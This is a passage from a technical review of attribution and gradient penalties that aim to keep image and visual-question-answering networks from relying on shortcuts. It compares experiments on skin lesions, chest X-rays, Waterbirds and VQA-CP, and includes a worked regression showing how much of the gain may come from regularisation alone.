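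This result is an exception to the success of penalties on planted shortcuts. Tao and Shokri's explanation is that the two parts of the loss can pull the weights in opposite directions. Another possible cause is the penalty itself. They describe it as the distance between the attributions and the marked region, so it would also penalize small gradients inside the region, which Ross and colleagues deliberately avoided doing. The masks also cover almost the whole image here, whereas on Decoy MNIST they cover only a small square.

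Tao and Shokri's own method uses the same annotations much more successfully. It alternates between training the network on the labels as usual and adjusting an added layer so that the features of the full image resemble those of a copy in which only the marked region is visible. This gave 87.8% on the birds with planted squares and 72.8% on the 1,000 foxes and cats. The annotations therefore contained useful information that the gradient penalty failed to exploit. Since the method doesn't constrain attributions, its success is not evidence about whether they are faithful.

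### Coloured patches in skin-lesion photographs

The most common test with a natural shortcut uses the skin-lesion photographs, where coloured patches appear only in benign cases. Rieger and colleagues retrained only the last layers of a VGG network that had already been trained on ordinary photographs. They tested it on photographs without patches and reported AUC and F1. F1 combines the share of malignant lesions that the network identifies with the share of its malignant predictions that are correct. Plain accuracy would be a poor measure because a network that labelled every lesion in their collection benign would be right 89% of the time.

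| Training method | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary training, patch images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Contextual-decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

The contextual-decomposition penalty improved all three figures slightly. Leaving out the images with patches, which needs no attributions, achieved half of the penalty's gain in AUC and more than half of its gain in F1. Each figure is an average over three runs, with a standard deviation below 0.006 for AUC and 0.012 for F1.

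The test may also understate how much the network relied on the patches, because AUC depends only on how the network ranks the lesions. If a patch adds a fixed amount to the benign score, the network ranks photographs without patches as it would if it ignored patches. The AUC on those photographs falls only if relying on patches kept the network from learning about the lesions themselves. A more revealing test would use photographs of malignant lesions next to patches, but the collection contains none.

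The penalty also raised AUC on the full test set, where the patches still predict the label. Giving up a useful cue should have lowered AUC, so the network must have improved in some other way. Rieger and colleagues take the increase as a sign of better generalisation to all examples, but a general regularising effect could produce the same result.

The input-gradient penalty may have scored poorly partly because of limited tuning. Memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and a low learning rate for it, and they could not try many settings. On a later version of the collection, Friedrich and colleagues got 88.1% accuracy with the same kind of penalty and 88.4% without it. None of their six methods improved accuracy on photographs without patches. They also noticed that when a network was penalised for using the patches, its attribution maps highlighted the dark corners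 of some photographs, which may be another shortcut. Testing on photographs without patches cannot show whether a network has switched to using the corners.

Ghitu and colleagues reach a different result by separately scoring benign lesions with patches, benign lesions without patches, and malignant lesions. A single overall score can hide a change in the worst group's accuracy. In their experiments, the input-gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered the average over the groups from 82.0% to 72.5%.

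### Masks from edited images

Natural shortcuts are hard to mask partly because someone has to find and outline them. In *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026) get their masks from the process that creates synthetic training images. They use an existing method, ALIA, in which an image generator changes a photograph's background according to a text prompt and leaves the main object alone. The mask consists of the pixels that differ between the original and edited images. The penalty is the squared gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to the masked pixels.

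The experiments used three datasets. Waterbirds has two classes, land birds and water birds, and its makers deliberately tied each class to a type of background. iWildCam contains pictures of wild animals from cameras around the world, and the test pictures differ from the training pictures in location and equipment. CUB contains pictures of 200 bird species and has no deliberately added shortcut. The table gives classification accuracy in percent.

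| Training data and loss | Waterbirds | iWildCam | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 62.2 | 75.0 | 70.8 |
| With edited photographs added | 71.4 | 83.5 | 71.7 |
| With edited photographs and the penalty | 80.7 | 84.4 | 72.0 |

The penalty added 9.3 points on Waterbirds, 0.9 on iWildCam and 0.3 on CUB. This is the clearest sign that the gain depends on the kind of data, because only the data changed. The gain is large where the dataset was built with a misleading background and the mask covers it, and small where no single background misleads the network. The iWildCam gain is close to the standard deviation between runs, 0.7 points. Viviano and colleagues likewise found that the benefit of masks on chest X-rays depended on how severe the shift was.

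Rough masks were sufficient. Many included leftover background or editing artefacts, and enlarging or shrinking the unmasked area by 30% lowered accuracy on Waterbirds by less than one point. On this dataset, adding the edited photographs helped about as much as adding the penalty afterwards, so more varied backgrounds accounted for much of the total gain.

Nagano and colleagues also ran controls that many papers omit, but on a different task. They trained a network to name the bird in a CUB photograph, then used its activation map to draw a box around the bird. They made the training images with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, and penalised each class's gradient on the part that came from the other photograph. The penalty raised the average box score from 62.3% to 65.1%. Both controls scored lower than training without a penalty, at 60.5% with random masks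 and 61.1% with a mask covering every pixel.

The content of the mask therefore mattered for drawing boxes, but the results behind the averages were mixed. The share of boxes that met a loose standard of overlap with the true box rose from 91.1% to 96.8%, while the share that met the strictest standard fell from 28.6% to 23.1%. Because the boxes come from the network's own map, the score measures where the map is high, not whether the network classifies shifted images correctly. The control does not show how much of the 9.3 points on Waterbirds a penalty with random masks would have produced.

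### Human maps without a known shortcut

Some researchers train a network's attribution maps to match the parts of an image that people consider important, as recorded through annotations or eye tracking, without targeting a particular shortcut. In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) did this for three two-class tasks, two of which involve a shift. In iris spoof detection, the network must tell real eyes from fakes such as printouts or glass prostheses, and the test uses a type of fake that was missing from the training data. In synthetic-face detection, most of the test fakes come from image generators that did not supply training images. The third task, finding abnormalities in chest X-rays, involves no deliberate shift.

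They used class activation maps, a simpler relative of Grad-CAM that weights the last feature maps by their connections to one class. Their baseline already includes an attribution penalty, which matches the map for the correct class to the human map. The three new versions also use the map for the wrong class:

- The difference version matches the correct-class map minus the wrong-class map to the human map.
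- The per-class version matches the correct-class map to the human map and the wrong-class map to its inverse.
- The contrast version matches the correct-class map to the human map and the wrong-class map to the inverse of the correct-class map.

The table gives the AUC averaged over their runs, with ten networks for each condition.

| Penalty | Iris spoofs | Synthetic faces | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
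| Correct-class map only | 0.786 | 0.602 | 0.866 |
| Difference | 0.770 | 0.651 | 0.857 |
| Per-class | 0.752 | 0.651 | 0.856 |
| Contrast | 0.790 | 0.609 | 0.855 |

No version was best on every task. The two that helped most with faces made iris detection worse, and all three versions slightly lowered the score on X-rays. The contrast version improved iris detection consistently across the seven types of fake, but never by more than 0.006, while the standard deviations ranged from 0.014 to 0.062.

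The gain on faces is larger, but it depends on the generator. The difference version raised the AUC from 0.713 to 0.804 on images from StyleGAN2, which also produced some of the training fakes, and improved detection of images from three closely related generators by similar amounts. Scores that were already poor fell further, from 0.576 to 0.555 on ProGAN images and from 0.376 to 0.348 on StarGAN images. So this penalty helped most with fakes related to those in the training data and did not help with less similar ones.

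These experiments compare one attribution penalty with another and include no network trained on labels alone, so they do not measure how much the human maps contributed. Piland and colleagues cite earlier work in which such maps improved generalisation, and their own results concern what the wrong-class map adds.

Attribution penalties can also help with shifts that involve no particular shortcut, such as degraded image quality. In one comparison on ordinary photographs, *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) adds a constraint on the steps by which an attribution method searches for the important region. Accuracy stayed at about 82.2% on clean images and rose in every group of corrupted images that the comparison covers. Image corruption has no fixed location that a mask could cover, so the improvement looks more like general robustness than the removal of a specific shortcut.

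## When accuracy improves, do the attributions improve too?

If an attribution penalty works as intended, accuracy on shifted data rises because the network has started using the intended features, and its attribution maps should show the change. But in some experiments accuracy has risen while the maps looked no better to an expert, and in others the maps have come to resemble what people look at while accuracy stayed the same.

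Viviano and colleagues expected accuracy and attribution maps to improve together. They hypothesised that a network would generalise better to shifted data if it learned to ignore everything outside the anatomy a doctor would use. They judged each map by how closely it matched a region marked as relevant, and measured this agreement alongside accuracy for six ways of training an 18-layer ResNet.

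### Six ways to train with the same masks

Ordinary training was the baseline. Two methods penalise attributions outside the relevant region: the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, and the version of GradMask that uses the gradient of the difference between the two outputs. The other three methods use the mask without computing attributions.

Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the relevant region, in a new order each time, and trains the network on the result. Shuffling destroys any pattern outside the region but keeps the same pixel values. At test time, the network gets intact images.

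ActDiff, short for activation difference, is Viviano and colleagues' own method. It makes a shuffled copy x̃ of each training image x and passes both through the network. If o(x) stands for the activations of one layer, the loss is

$$L = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda\,\|o(\tilde x)-o(x)\|_2$$

The penalty is small when shuffling the background hardly changes the activations. The adversarial method has the same aim. A second network learns to classify activations as coming from an intact or a shuffled image, while the main network learns to make the two kinds of activations indistinguishable.

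To score the maps, Viviano and colleagues computed the input gradient of the positive class's output for images of that class, took absolute values and smoothed them. They then selected the pixels with the highest values, as many as the relevant region contains. The overlap is the number of pixels in both the selection and the region, divided by the number in at least one of them. Because the two sets are the same size, an overlap of J means that a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of the selected pixels is inside the region. For example, an overlap of 0.40 means that about 57% of them are inside.

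### Counting crosses

In an artificial task, each image contains one or two crosses, and the network has to tell how many. Every image also has a small square in one of the bottom corners. In the 500 training images, the square is on the right when there are two crosses and on the left when there is one. The validation and test images reverse this, so a network that relies on the square ranks every pair of images in the wrong order and gets an AUC of 0.

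Ordinary training produced this failure. Masked training, ActDiff and the adversarial method all solved the task. The two gradient penalties kept the network from depending on the square, but they made training unstable, and the networks never reached the best scores. Across all the trained networks, higher overlap tended to go with higher AUC, as hypothesized.

Masked training was an exception even here. It generalised well, but its average map, unlike those of the other methods, did not move away from the square. One possible reason is that the network never saw an intact square during training, so it could learn neither to use the square nor to ignore it.

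### Hospitals and X-ray views

The other two tasks use real chest X-rays. In one, the network must detect an enlarged heart in images from NIH and from PadChest, a Spanish collection. In the training set, 90% of the positive cases came from PadChest and 10% from NIH, and the validation and test sets reversed these proportions. Each set had equal numbers of positive and negative cases and of images from each source, so a network that relied on the source would do well in training and badly at test. Earlier networks had often given importance to the patient's shoulder, so Viviano and colleagues masked everything outside a central circle in each image.

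In the other task, the network had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the view, meaning whether the X-ray beam passed through the chest from front to back or back to front. Again, 90% of the positive training cases came from one view, and the validation and test sets reversed this. The relevant regions were boxes around the signs of pneumonia. The training sets were fairly small, with 5,542 images for the heart task and 2,696 for pneumonia.

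The table gives averages over ten networks per method, each with a different random seed. An earlier version of the paper has the same AUCs in these rows but different overlaps, so the table includes both sets of overlaps.

| Shortcut | Training method | AUC | Overlap, published version | Overlap, earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Hospital | Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
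| Hospital | GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Hospital | Input-gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| View | Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| View | ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

With the hospital shortcut, masked training had the highest AUC, but GradMask clearly had better maps. With the view shortcut, ActDiff raised AUC by 0.48 but barely changed the overlap. The direction of the smallest changes in overlap is unreliable. ActDiff's overlap fell by 0.02 in the published version and rose by 0.02 in the earlier one. Masked training's overlap with the hospital shortcut fell slightly with input gradients but rose from 0.33 to 0.38 with integrated gradients. These changes are all too small to explain ActDiff's gain in accuracy.

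GradMask's result with the view shortcut is harder to classify because the maps and the AUC both improved, but the network was still no better than guessing. In the earlier version of the paper, GradMask's overlap of 0.22 was the best of any method on that task, and its AUC rose from 0.20 to 0.49.

Viviano and colleagues also trained every method on versions of the data without the shortcuts. On hearts, ordinary training then reached an AUC of 0.93. The two gradient penalties matched it, masked training scored 0.90, and ActDiff fell to 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between networks. On pneumonia, ordinary training reached 0.76 and the gradient penalties 0.75, while the adversarial method scored 0.65, ActDiff 0.60 and masked training 0.50. So the largest losses were in the methods that had gained most on the data with the view shortcut. In the earlier version, GradMask's maps improved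 on hearts from 0.66 to 0.71 even without a shortcut, but AUC rose by only 0.01. One would expect this if there was no shortcut to remove.

Viviano and colleagues conclude that the two measures do not correspond closely, and that the cause of poor generalisation may not always lie in a particular part of the image. They came to doubt that saliency maps can diagnose whether a network has learned the wrong features. When they compared average maps for correct and incorrect predictions, they saw an obvious difference in the crosses task but not in the X-rays.

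### How far the X-ray results go

These results are weaker evidence against attribution penalties than they may appear, because the clearest cases of accuracy rising without better attribution maps come from masked training and ActDiff, neither of which penalises attributions. GradMask does penalise them, and it improved both accuracy and the attribution maps with the hospital shortcut.

The input-gradient penalty was probably too weak to have much effect. Viviano and colleagues searched for a penalty weight λ between 0.0001 and 10, and in both X-ray tasks with a shortcut they selected 0.0001, the lowest value available. With the view shortcut, the resulting networks scored 0.21, compared with 0.20 for ordinary training.

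ActDiff's large gain is also hard to attribute to its penalty. When Viviano and colleagues repeated the search and allowed much smaller values of λ, it selected a λ of about 10⁻¹² for the view task, and AUC was still 0.71. They suspect that even a tiny weight has a strong effect when the relevant regions are small. But the search also selected a learning rate almost 600 times lower than the one for ordinary training, which seems at least as likely to have caused the gain. If the gain had little to do with the mask, there is no reason to expect better attribution maps.

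The gain also depended on tuning with shifted data. In another experiment, Viviano and colleagues fixed λ at 1 and used a validation set with the same shortcut as the training set. With the view shortcut, ActDiff then scored 0.33 on the test set and ordinary training 0.37, while masked training scored highest, at 0.43. With the hospital shortcut, masked training still scored 0.78, GradMask 0.74 and ordinary training 0.64. Masked training on the hospital task is therefore the more dependable example of accuracy rising without clearly better maps, even though ActDiff's gain is larger.

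The circular mask is a crude guide to the intended feature. It marks only the edges of the image as irrelevant, but Zech and colleagues found cues about the hospital across most of the image. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) describes networks that still used cues about the source of the data even in images cropped to the lungs. A network can therefore keep all its attributions inside the circle and still use the hospital shortcut.

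The view is even harder to mask, because it changes the appearance of the whole chest. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) shows that a network trained only on ordinary photographs already separates the two views. After the network was trained to detect pneumonia, a simple classifier could predict the view from its pneumonia score alone. A network that stopped using such a cue might still use the same parts of the lungs but respond to different patterns there. Its attribution map would then hardly change, though it could still be faithful.

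The overlap measure can also miss a real change, because it counts pixels without weighting them by attribution. Suppose the relevant region covers half of the image and a hospital's metal token covers 1%. The token makes up at most 2% of the selected pixels, even if it has a third of the total attribution. If the network stopped using the token, the share of selected pixels inside the region would rise by at most two percentage points.

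When researchers know where the shortcut is, they can measure the attribution on it directly. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, put text tags on X-rays and measured what share of the strongest quarter of input gradients fell on the tags. With their penalty, which acts on the activations inside the network, that share was less than 1%. They also found that with input-gradient penalties, the tags could reappear in the activations of deeper layers, where a pixel-level map may not show them.

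A poor score may also result from an unreliable saliency map. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) compared eight attribution methods, and each failed at least one test of trustworthiness. On one of the two datasets, five of the eight failed a test of whether the map changes when the network's parameters are randomised. Viviano and colleagues used three kinds of map, which reduces but does not eliminate the risk that their result depends on one bad method.

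Finally, ten networks per method are few for detecting small differences. With the hospital shortcut, masked training leads ordinary training by 0.07, with standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.05 between networks. This lead is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### A larger test without a threshold

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) study a different question in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, but they avoid the problems of small samples and thresholds. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH X-rays without an attribution penalty, then tested them on 25,554 images from NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an image showed a particular finding. If good maps indicate good features, the maps should be more concentrated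 on the chest when the network is right than when it is wrong.

Their measure divides the share of a map's total positive attribution that falls inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies, so a uniform map scores 1. The convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps had median scores between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, whether or not a reported finding was correct.

Chapagai and colleagues then ranked reported findings by the map score, hoping to place correct ones above false alarms. For the convolutional network, this ranking was no better than guessing at NIH (AUC 0.484) and Stanford (0.487), but its AUC was 0.618 in Hanoi. Ranking by the network's own confidence worked better at all three sites, with AUCs between 0.607 and 0.685. For the transformer, the map score's AUC never exceeded 0.536.

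Among findings with similar confidence, those with more chest-centred maps were slightly more often wrong at NIH but more often right in Hanoi. Adding the map score to an error detector that Chapagai and colleagues fitted at NIH therefore made it worse in Hanoi. Much of the reversal probably came from differences in the mix of findings at each hospital, since the map score barely predicted errors for most individual findings at either one.

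Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm rests on strong evidence for the disease, and that this evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a correct finding. Thresholds and small samples alone therefore probably do not explain the weak relation that Viviano and colleagues found. But the chest is a broad region. These comparisons are also between decisions of the same network, so they do not show whether a penalty that improves a network's maps also improves its accuracy.

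### Training attention on human gaze

Maps can also change while accuracy stays the same. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) fine-tuned ViT-B/16, a vision transformer already trained to classify photographs. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and combines information from them using attention weights. Knights computed the network's maps by attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights across all twelve layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the final answer.

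The human maps came from SALICON, which has 10,000 training photographs with records of where people looked, collected with a computer mouse as a substitute for eye tracking. Knights trained a control network in the same way but paired each photograph with the map of a different one. The control therefore got the same amount of human data, but without the information about which parts of a given image matter.

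The loss had two equally weighted terms. One measured the difference between the network's attention map and the human map. The other penalised any change in the final internal state, which the classifier uses to produce its answer. Only the attention weights, about a third of all parameters, could change.

On five measures of agreement, the fine-tuned network's maps were modestly closer to the human maps than those of the original network or the control. People gave small objects more attention than large ones, by 0.030 on Knights's scale of attention density, while the original network gave large objects more, by 0.007. The fine-tuned network gave small objects more attention by 0.009, less than a third of the human difference, and the control showed no difference. The fine-tuned network's attention also became slightly more concentrated, which reduced its difference from people on that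 measure by about a tenth.

Accuracy did not change on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, or on ObjectNet, which shows objects from varied angles and against varied backgrounds. Knights calculated Bayes factors of 222, 243 and 89 respectively, meaning the data were that many times more likely if there was no difference in accuracy than if there was one. These Bayes factors grow with the number of images when there is no difference, so ObjectNet's is lower partly because it has fewer images.

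The training procedure made unchanged accuracy likely. The classifier was frozen, so if the second term of the loss had reached zero on an image, the network would have made the same prediction as before, whatever its attention map looked like. There was also no known shortcut that human gaze could have corrected. Knights shows maps becoming more human-like without a gain in accuracy, whereas in masked training on the hospital task, accuracy rose without clearly better maps. The Knights result does not rule out a gain in accuracy where a shortcut is present.

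A similar procedure worsened both the maps and the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The correlation between its maps and the human ones fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights attributes the contrast to the transformer's separate attention weights, which training can adjust without disturbing what the rest of the network has learned. But Knights also changed the procedure for the ResNet, using Grad-CAM maps, retraining only the last block of layers, halving the learning rate and giving the attention term a weight of 0.01 instead of 1. The training may simply have failed, since the maps moved away from the target they were supposed to match.

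Other recent studies of attention report mixed results. *CAMAL* (2026) uses outlines of objects to guide a network's attention. It often generalised better than ordinary training and about as well as earlier methods of guiding attention. *CAMAL* suggests that such methods may improve attention more than task performance. In robot control, *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026) gives examples in which the maps that looked most sensible to people came from the policy that performed worse when backgrounds changed. The comparison is between different kinds of network, so it does not show how improving one network's maps through training would affect its performance.

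*Gaze-VLM* (2025) trained vision-language models to attend to the places where people looked in first-person video. Performance improved on every task, and 68% of the model's ten most attended patches fell within the human gaze area, compared with 42% for a model trained without gaze data. The authors consider the closer match a key reason for the improvement, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of attending to the right places from that of the extra training signal. A control with shuffled gaze maps, like the one Knights used, could help to separate them.

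## Could the gain come from regularisation alone?

An attribution penalty can raise accuracy on shifted data even if its mask contains no useful information. Any penalty on input gradients discourages a model from depending heavily on a single feature, and a shortcut is often the feature the model depends on most. A two-feature regression that can be solved by hand shows how large this effect can be.

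### A regression with one shortcut

Suppose a model must predict a number y with mean 0 and variance 1. The intended feature is x₁ = y + e, where e is independent noise with variance 0.25. The shortcut x₂ equals y in the training data, but in the test data it is independent of y, with the same variance. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so its input gradients are its weights, and an attribution penalty adds λ(m₁w₁² + m₂w₂²) to the training error.

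On the training data, the prediction misses y by (1 − w₁ − w₂)y − w₁e. The average square of this, plus the penalty, is

$$(1-w_1-w_2)^2+v_1w_1^2+v_2w_2^2,\qquad v_1=0.25+\lambda m_1,\quad v_2=\lambda m_2$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives v₁w₁ = v₂w₂ = 1 − w₁ − w₂. On the test data, where x₂ is only noise, the average squared error is (1 − w₁)² + 0.25w₁² + w₂².

Without a penalty, v₂ is 0, so w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. The model uses only the shortcut, and its test error is 1 + 1 = 2. With λ = 1 and a mask on the shortcut, 0.25w₁ = w₂ = 1 − w₁ − w₂, which gives w₁ = 2/3 and w₂ = 1/6. The test error is then 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/36 = 0.25. If the mask covers both features, 1.25w₁ = w₂ = 1 − w₁ − w₂, which gives w₁ ≈ 0.29 and w₂ ≈ 0.36.

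| Features penalised (λ = 1) | w₁ (intended) | w₂ (shortcut) | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Shortcut only | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Intended feature only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The correct mask lowers the test error by 1.75. The uniform penalty lowers it by 1.34, even though it contains no information about which feature is the shortcut, and the model trained with it still gives the shortcut more weight than the intended feature. The error falls partly because the penalty spreads the weight over both features, since two medium-sized weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight. The penalty also shrinks the weights overall, which reduces the error when the shortcut fails. A model that always predicted 0 would have a test error of 1, half that of the model without a penalty.

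A stronger uniform penalty does not close the gap. It works best at a λ of about 1.2, where the test error is still 0.66. As λ grows further, both weights approach 0 and the error approaches 1. With the correct mask, the error instead approaches 0.20, the lowest that any linear model can reach on this test.

A random mask acts like a weaker uniform penalty. If it covers each feature with probability ½ and changes at every training step, the average penalty is half the uniform penalty, and the test error is 0.72. A mask that covers only the intended feature has no effect, because the model was not using that feature.

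The training error is almost the same with the correct mask (0.14) as with the uniform penalty (0.15). Even a model that made the best possible use of x₁ alone would have a training error of 0.20 because x₁ is noisy, while the shortcut predicts the training labels perfectly.

### Gradient penalties as added noise

Uniform gradient penalties are 25 years older than the masked penalty of Ross and colleagues. In 1992, Drucker and LeCun introduced double backpropagation, which adds the squared input gradient of the loss to the loss. They used this penalty without a mask to improve accuracy on ordinary test data.

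In 1995, Bishop showed that adding a little random noise to the inputs during training has nearly the same effect as a gradient penalty. If the noise Δ has variance σ² in every feature, the output for the noisy input is about f(x) + Δ·∇f(x). Averaging the squared error over the noise then gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\Delta\big(y-f(x+\Delta)\big)^2\approx\big(y-f(x)\big)^2+\sigma^2\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$$

The approximation leaves out a term with second derivatives, but that term averages to zero once the model predicts as well as it can. The formula is exact for a linear model, so in the regression the uniform penalty is the same as adding noise of variance 1 to both features, and the masked penalty is the same as adding that noise only to the shortcut.

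This explains the weights in the table. With noise on the shortcut alone, the noise variances are 0.25 for the intended feature and 1 for the shortcut, so the intended feature gets four times as much weight. With noise on both, the variances are 1.25 and 1, so the shortcut is still the more reliable feature. In a deep network the equivalence holds only for small changes to the input, and limiting the effect of large changes takes much stronger smoothing.

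*The Matching Principle* (Rajput, 2026) examines how much a well-aimed penalty improves on a uniform one. It considers shifts, such as sensor noise, that change the input by Δ but not the label. The matrix Σ_task = E[ΔΔᵀ] describes the directions in which these shifts move the input. The penalty is λ Tr(JᵀJΣ′), where J is the derivative of the network's internal representation with respect to the input, and the designer chooses Σ′. If Σ′ is the identity matrix, the penalty weights all directions equally, as a uniform gradient penalty does. A mask m corresponds to a Σ′ with m on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

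In Rajput's linear model, the penalty turns the original weights v into w = (I + 2λΣ′)⁻¹v, and the sensitivity to the shift is wᵀΣ_task w. The main theorem is that raising λ can bring this sensitivity arbitrarily close to zero for every v only if Σ′ covers every direction in which the inputs move. A uniform penalty always does, so Rajput recommends it as the default when the directions are unknown.

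The uniform penalty becomes less efficient as the number of features grows. Suppose the inputs move in only one direction, λ is 1, and the diagonal entries of Σ′ add up to 1 whichever directions they cover. By Rajput's formula, a penalty on the right direction cuts the sensitivity ninefold, and a penalty on a different direction leaves it unchanged. A uniform penalty cuts it fourfold with two features, but by only 4% with a hundred. A uniform penalty a hundred times stronger would also achieve the ninefold cut, but would reduce sensitivity to the useful features just as much. The content of a mask should therefore matter more for a small shortcut in a large image than in the two-feature regression.

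However, Rajput explicitly excludes shifts in which a spurious feature's relation to the label changes, and most attribution penalties target these shifts. Another difference is that penalising one feature in the linear model does not increase the weight on another, whereas in the regression the mask on the shortcut raised the weight on the intended feature from 0 to 0.67. Without that rise, the test error would have been 1.03 instead of 0.25. The penalties rank in the same order in both models, with the correct one best and the uniform one second, but the theorem does not prove this order for shortcuts.

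### Constraints and the number of labels

A constraint on attributions also leaves fewer models for training to choose from, which can improve accuracy even if there is no shortcut. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, prove a bound for a model h that fits n labelled examples as well as possible while satisfying such a constraint. Leaving out small corrections for checking the constraint on a limited sample, the bound is

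$$\mathrm{err}(h)\;\le\;\mathrm{err}(h^*_C)+2R_n(\mathcal H_C)+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here 𝓗_C is the set of models that satisfy the constraint, h*_C is the best of them, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a set can fit random labels on n examples.

Removing models from the set for any reason can only lower Rₙ. A meaningless constraint can therefore help too, as long as it leaves some accurate models. The constraint's content affects the first term, which rises if the constraint excludes the best models.

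The benefit can be large. For linear models and inputs spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions, a constraint that keeps the weights within 0.3 radians (17°) of a reference direction cuts the usual bound on Rₙ to about 30% of its value, according to the formula of Pukdee and colleagues. Without the constraint, the same reduction would take about eleven times as many labels. But the reference direction must already be close to that of a good model, and a mask provides far less information than that.

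The bound compares errors on the same kind of data the model learned from, so it does not apply when a shortcut fails at test time. In experiments by Pukdee and colleagues, the constraints helped mainly when labels were scarce, and adding the constraint to the loss as an ordinary penalty did not always enforce it. In one experiment, a two-layer network trained with this penalty and 20 examples of the correct gradient failed to satisfy the constraint on new inputs.

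### Random cues in visual question answering

The best-known test of the regularisation explanation comes from visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) studied two methods that had improved accuracy by 8 to 10 points on the VQA-CPv2 dataset. In VQA-CPv2, the most common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. For yes/no questions, for example, "no" is more common in training and "yes" at test. The shortcut is to give the most common training answer without looking at the image.

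Both methods start from UpDn, a network that divides the image into regions. They measure an answer's sensitivity to a region by adding up the derivatives of the answer's probability with respect to that region's features. HINT penalises the network if the order of two regions by sensitivity differs from their order in a human attention map. SCR (self-critical reasoning) sorts the regions into influential and non-influential ones. It penalises the network if the correct answer is more sensitive to a non-influential region than to an influential one, or if a wrong answer is more sensitive than the correct one to the region that matters most for the correct answer. Neither method directly penalises reliance on the question, where the shortcut is.

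Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned a trained UpDn network on the examples with human cues, which for HINT were 9% of the data. The cues were attention maps for HINT and regions derived from written explanations for SCR. As controls, they used three kinds of meaningless cue. Irrelevant cues replaced each importance score s with 1 − s, so the least important regions became the most important. Fixed random cues were numbers between 0 and 1 drawn once, and variable random cues were redrawn on every pass through the data. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

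| Cues | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Fixed random | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Variable random | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

The meaningless cues came within 0.2 points of the human ones, while the gains over UpDn were 8 to 9 points. No control differed from the human cues by a statistically significant amount. That alone does not prove the methods are equal, but the differences are also too small to matter.

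The networks also tended to get the same questions right. Shrestha and colleagues counted how often two networks were both right or both wrong. This overlap was 89 to 92% between networks trained with human cues and each control, compared with 84% between HINT and UpDn and 86% between SCR and UpDn. Two unrelated networks with these accuracies would overlap on about half of the questions. For HINT, the controls agreed with each other on even more questions, 94 to 97%. The human cues may therefore have influenced which questions the network answered correctly, but not how many.

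Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to forgetting. Training accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points, and they propose that the networks lost some of what they had learned about the usual answers. This loss helps on VQA-CPv2 but should hurt where the usual answers stay the same. On VQAv2, a related dataset without the shift, accuracy did fall, from 64.4% to 61.3% with human cues for both methods. HINT's accuracy fell further with meaningless cues, to between 59.4% and 60.3%, so the content of the cues mattered there. SCR did as well with random cues as with human ones.

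To test the explanation directly, they designed a regulariser that uses neither cues nor sensitivities. It adds a second loss that pushes the scores of all answers, including the correct one, towards zero. When applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, it raised test accuracy on VQA-CPv2 to 48.9% and reduced training accuracy less than HINT or SCR did. When it was applied to all the data, test accuracy was 48.2%.

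Nearly all of the improvement was on yes/no questions. UpDn answered 41.1% of them correctly, which is worse than random guessing. HINT with human cues reached 65.2% and SCR 70.3%, while the cue-free regulariser reached 69.8%. On number questions, which require finding and counting objects, every method scored between 11% and 14%.

SCR's totals were equal with human and meaningless cues, but its scores differed by question type. On the remaining questions, such as what a swimmer is doing, SCR scored 48.0% with human cues and 45.1 to 46.4% with the controls, which scored higher on yes/no questions. The gap on the remaining questions arose mostly because the meaningless cues lowered accuracy, since UpDn scored 47.2% on them and the cue-free regulariser 47.8%.

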